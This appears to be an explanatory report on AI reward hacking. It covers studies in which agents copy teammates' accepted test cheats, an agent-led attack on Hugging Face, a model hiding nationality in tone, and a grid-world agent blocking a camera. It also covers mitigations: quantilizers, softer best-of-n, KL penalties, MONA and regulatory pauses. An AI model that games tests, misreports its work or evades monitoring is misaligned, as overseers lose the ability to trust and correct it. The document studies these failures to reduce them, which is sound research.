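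These two figures probably exaggerate the effect. The teammates were real agents working on the same problem, so an agent was more likely to see a cheat if the problem invited cheating. In a later experiment, Vaid chose what the record contained. With no change to the models' weights, one accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

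Luna's cheating rate started at 44% in that experiment largely because the instructions included a sentence stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Adding this sentence raised the number of agents with an empty record that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, much as Llama did when its training prompt allowed reward hacking. But permission isn't the whole explanation, because agents could also learn how to cheat from the record. Even when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% copied the cheat.

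The effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly disappeared once the context was gone. Agents that had seen one cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Warnings from honest teammates could also reduce cheating. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat.

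A second study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It put 1,260 agents based on seven models into teams and gave them impossible programming tasks. In some teams, a scripted teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone did. The cheating rate was 66.2% in these teams and 62.9% in teams where the teammate stayed silent. When the teammate instead said that it had reported the problem honestly, the rate was 55.7%.

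The two studies don't contradict each other. Ozer and colleagues told agents that they had already failed three times, so most cheated without any encouragement, which left some models little room to cheat more. Their agents also read a short message about a different task, while Vaid's saw working code for their own problem, often with the system's approval. The Hugging Face agents were closer to Vaid's because they shared working methods, though nobody in charge had approved those methods.

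Vaid is the preprint's only author and hasn't yet released the data, and language models made the final judgement about which submissions were cheats. Still, the effect was so large in several models that modest judging errors wouldn't remove it. It shows that testing an agent alone can greatly underestimate how badly the same model will behave in a group.

The set-up may not be the only cause. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid suggests that Claude's training may partly explain this. But other Claude models may not do as well, and the result may not hold in every set-up. Vaid also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

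### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could save copies of a model before, during and after RL and give each copy the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation. Some tasks would contain an exploit easy enough for every copy to use, and others would contain a hard one. If RL made the model more willing to cheat, later copies should use even the easy exploit more often. If RL only made the model more capable, all the copies should use the easy exploit about equally often, but later ones should succeed more often with the hard one. If the set-up caused most of the cheating, even the earliest copy should cheat often, and all the copies should mostly stop when researchers make the tasks solvable and remove the messages from other agents.

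Another copy should get equally long RL on tasks without loopholes, because otherwise a rise in cheating could come from RL in general rather than from rewards for cheating. Jose and Stastny made this comparison with Llama, and Alparslan and colleagues gave OLMo the same test throughout its training, but neither model was capable of anything like the Hugging Face attack.

For the model behind most of the attack, the closest published evidence is OpenAI's review of its old training records. OpenAI's new test of how often a model breaks into other systems would suit the experiment, but in its technical report OpenAI uses the test to compare instructions and software, not stages of training. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and its researchers couldn't run the internal model. OpenAI has since encrypted that model and restricted access to it, so for now only OpenAI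 could run the experiment.

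## Can developers reduce optimization pressure and keep the capability?

Developers don't need to know exactly what caused the Hugging Face attack to try to prevent another. If optimization pressure contributed, weakening it should help, provided the models stay useful. Permitting an exploit during training changes what a model learns from the pressure but doesn't reduce it. Scientist AI's designers want to avoid rewarding outcomes at all. Several other methods keep the search for high scores but limit how far it can go.

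### Picking at random from the best actions

*Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash. People's trades almost never cause a crash, so a quantilizer that picks from those trades would rarely cause one either.

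Suppose the trusted distribution gives action a the probability D(a). The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so picking only from them divides each one's probability by q. All other actions get a probability of zero. For every action, then,

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm that a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

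quantilizer's expected harm ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution / q

If a person's choice has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times that chance, or one in 10,000. Developers don't need to know which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the proxy, because the limit holds even if every harmful action scores in the top 1%.

A KL penalty protects against rare actions much less than a quantilizer does. In the example based on Kwa and colleagues' work, a model went from giving a hugely overrated answer once in a billion times to giving one 1% of the time, yet its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a larger divergence, 4.6 nats, but would give such an answer at most once in 10 million times.

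The same inequality limits success. If people solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most 1% of the time. Raising that limit to 50% would require q = 0.0002, which raises the limit on disasters to one in 200. If people never solve the problem, no value of q helps. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people already do fairly well and that almost never end in disaster.

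The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. If each decision carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, 10,000 independent decisions carry a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 1% for the person. If a disaster takes three steps and the quantilizer picks each step separately, the whole sequence can become a million (100³) times as likely as it would be for the person. Picking among complete plans would avoid this, but developers would then need a trusted distribution of such plans.

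One objection is that a quantilizer might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid doing so if building a maximizer would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. This is less reassuring if that distribution is based on the actions of programmers, who write optimization programs all the time.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simulated games with flawed rewards. In one, a robot was supposed to travel forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and an RL agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They did better than RL on the true objective in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the robot game, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

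The top 1% of the 3,835 demonstrations in the robot game is only 38 demonstrations, so a strict quantilizer needs a lot of data. Carey also proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if the proxy can't underrate actions by more than a fixed amount. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, plain imitation has the best guarantee. It is unclear how to build a quantilizer on a larger scale, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

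### Choosing less strictly at run time

Developers who use best-of-n can reduce the pressure without retraining the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. If it rises and then falls, a developer who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can find the peak and stop there.

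*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The system drew 75 candidate actions each time. In one condition, always taking the highest-scoring candidate led to safe completion of 48.7% of tasks, with violations in 7.8%. Favouring high scorers without always taking the top one raised safe completion to 53.0% and cut violations to 5.2%. Both methods did better than no selection, which led to safe completion of 43.8% of tasks and violations in 10.3%.

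Reducing the pressure therefore improved both performance and safety, presumably because the strictest selection had gone past the peak. But the gain was small and nearly disappeared when the researchers added noise to the model's output. The best reported setting also differed between conditions, so a developer would have to tune it for each use.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps selection strict but lowers an answer's score when the system is uncertain about it. This helps if the system is more uncertain about exploits than about ordinary good answers. The method would still let through exploits that look ordinary, and it might reject excellent but unusual answers.

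### Staying close to an imitator

In RL, developers more often limit the pressure with a KL penalty for moving away from a model trained by imitation. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even if the imitator was trained only on trustworthy people's behavior, because it still gives some probability to actions those people would never take.

Suppose a careful engineer would never delete a company's backups. An imitator trained without examples of the engineer in a similar situation might give deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that always deletes the backups then has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the engineer. Training makes the imitator assign reasonable probabilities to what the engineer does, but doesn't force it to rule out everything the engineer wouldn't do.

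More demonstrations may not fix this. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every explanation a computer program could express and favours the shorter ones. One explanation of the records is "act like the engineer". Another is "act like the engineer until a certain event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". If the event has never happened, both explanations fit the records equally well.

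If the second explanation takes 20 more bits to write down than the first, the imitator gives it about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) as much weight. An RL agent could wait for the event and then pursue reward for the rest of its existence, for a total penalty of about 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats. Extra demonstrations rule out only the events they contain, and new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. Self-driving cars have a similar problem, since they keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

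Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. The original model played a student, and an RL-trained agent played a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which was scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

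Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the original model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per word is low.

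In the experiment, RL made the teacher's silence the norm, a simple behaviour to which the imitator had given some probability. That behaviour isn't catastrophic, though, and Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator. The experiment also doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theory assumes.

The proposed remedy is the cautious imitator that asks for help, from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues. It considers several plausible models of the engineer and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose that in one model the engineer fixes a broken program 90% of the time and edits the tests 10% of the time, while in another the engineer always fixes the program. The imitator then fixes the program 90% of the time, never edits the tests, and asks for help the other 10% of the time.

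If one of the plausible models of the engineer is accurate, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer would. In that case, any KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the engineer.

The remedy depends on people being available to help, and nobody knows a practical way to build a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system's performance. They expect the remedy to allow "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best possible.

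### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps RL but changes which rewards affect which actions. Ordinary RL strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why it worked. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer thinks are good.

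In one MONA experiment, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing those tests. An overseer rates whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the program then earns 1 on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Under ordinary RL, the totals are 1.9 and 1.5, so training strengthens the habit of writing easy tests. Under MONA, writing either kind earns 0.9, so training does not favour easy tests, even if the overseer never notices that they are easy.

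That is roughly what happened when they trained versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary RL produced easy tests, high rewards and programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests, while MONA produced lower rewards and better programs. Both methods used the same starting model and ratings, so the difference came from how far back RL passed the rewards to earlier steps. This is some of the clearest evidence that developers can reduce a harmful kind of pressure and end up with a more useful model.

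In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debt as very low compared with income, but for an English applicant with the same finances it stressed how little money was left over. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

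The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but some still did it well without cheating. Developers could therefore adjust how far ahead an agent plans to suit the accuracy of the approval.

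MONA stops working if the approval depends on what happens after the model acts. Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision to rate the rewritten application. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the copy responded to the tone. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without checking whether it worked.

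MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just stores the expected answers. And it keeps a system from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. A Go program trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move AlphaGo played in 2016 that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The two language-model experiments used flawed rewards, so they don't show how much capability a system would lose under MONA when outcomes are a good guide to quality. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and are developing it for much more capable ones.

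*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA in the same grid world with a trained model as the overseer. In the original results, ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. Heath's best run with a trained overseer also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and its agent failed at nearly everything, so it had few chances to cheat. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether trained overseers would work with full training. The practical question remains open, because nobody has a perfect overseer for real tasks.

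### Rules about how developers train

Governments could also restrict the most dangerous combination of training and capability. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of a capable enough agent probably wouldn't reveal this.

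This proposal fits the joint hypothesis, since it doesn't restrict all capable systems or all systems that learn from rewards. But regulators would have to decide how capable an agent must be, and how far ahead it must plan, for the restrictions to apply. They might be able to test those abilities even if they couldn't test whether an agent would use them against people, but an agent that was already deceptive could hide its abilities too.

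In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves paused some RL, but not AI work in general.

These pauses fit the view that RL is the dangerous stage of training, but a company that worried only about capability would also have a reason to pause RL first. Agents use tools and try things out during RL, whereas a model learning to predict text has no chance to break into anything.

A pause also reduces pressure only while it lasts. If developers resume with the same rewards, the model gets the same training a few weeks later, so the benefit depends on what they change during the pause. OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier RL runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

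Such a case is harder to make for a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers would have to argue that the rewards have few serious flaws, that the agents can't escape their test environment, and that someone would notice if they did. A promise to keep the model within 20 nats of a trustworthy imitator wouldn't be enough, as the silent teacher shows.

By the end of November 2026, restrictions no longer targeted only RL. Anthropic's delay of text prediction and the limits Altman and Brockman proposed fit the capability hypothesis better than the summer's pauses did.

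### What developers would lose, and how they could get it back

Much of the capability that developers sell comes from RL. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, it made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, which matters to a customer who wants a working program without having to check 100 versions. Developers keep using RL despite its side effects. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents still often cheat, sometimes while mentioning the instructions that forbid it in their written reasoning.

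If a rule made RL more difficult, developers could replace some of it with search at run time. Suppose a base model solves a programming problem honestly 10% of the time and fakes the timer 0.1% of the time. An honest solution scores 1, a faked one scores 1.2 and a failure scores 0. If the developer samples 12 attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one, it passes the tests 72% of the time and fakes the timer 1.2% of the time. RL under the KL formula would fake the timer about 1.3% of the time at the same pass rate, so the developer could comply with the rule and still get almost as much cheating.

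Run-time search has the advantage of leaving the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer who finds the exploit can fix the scorer and keep using the same model. RL that rewards cheating can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, as it did with Llama. Selecting among a model's answers doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't retrain the model.

However, search uses more compute each time someone runs the model, so developers would want to train its results into the model. They could fine-tune the model on the answers that search selected, or distil a model that someone else had trained with RL. A rule that covered only models trained with RL would miss both.

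Rules based on the amount of computation used in training have a similar gap, because an agent can also gain ability from computation at run time. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. These rules would cover an agent whether it learned from rewards, copied another model or searched at run time.

Developers can also improve an agent by repeatedly revising its instructions. Wahi points out that people can read those instructions and restore an earlier version more easily than they can read or reverse what a network has learned. But limiting how many words change wouldn't reliably limit optimization pressure, since a single line can change behaviour a great deal, as the sentence about accepted code did in Vaid's experiments.
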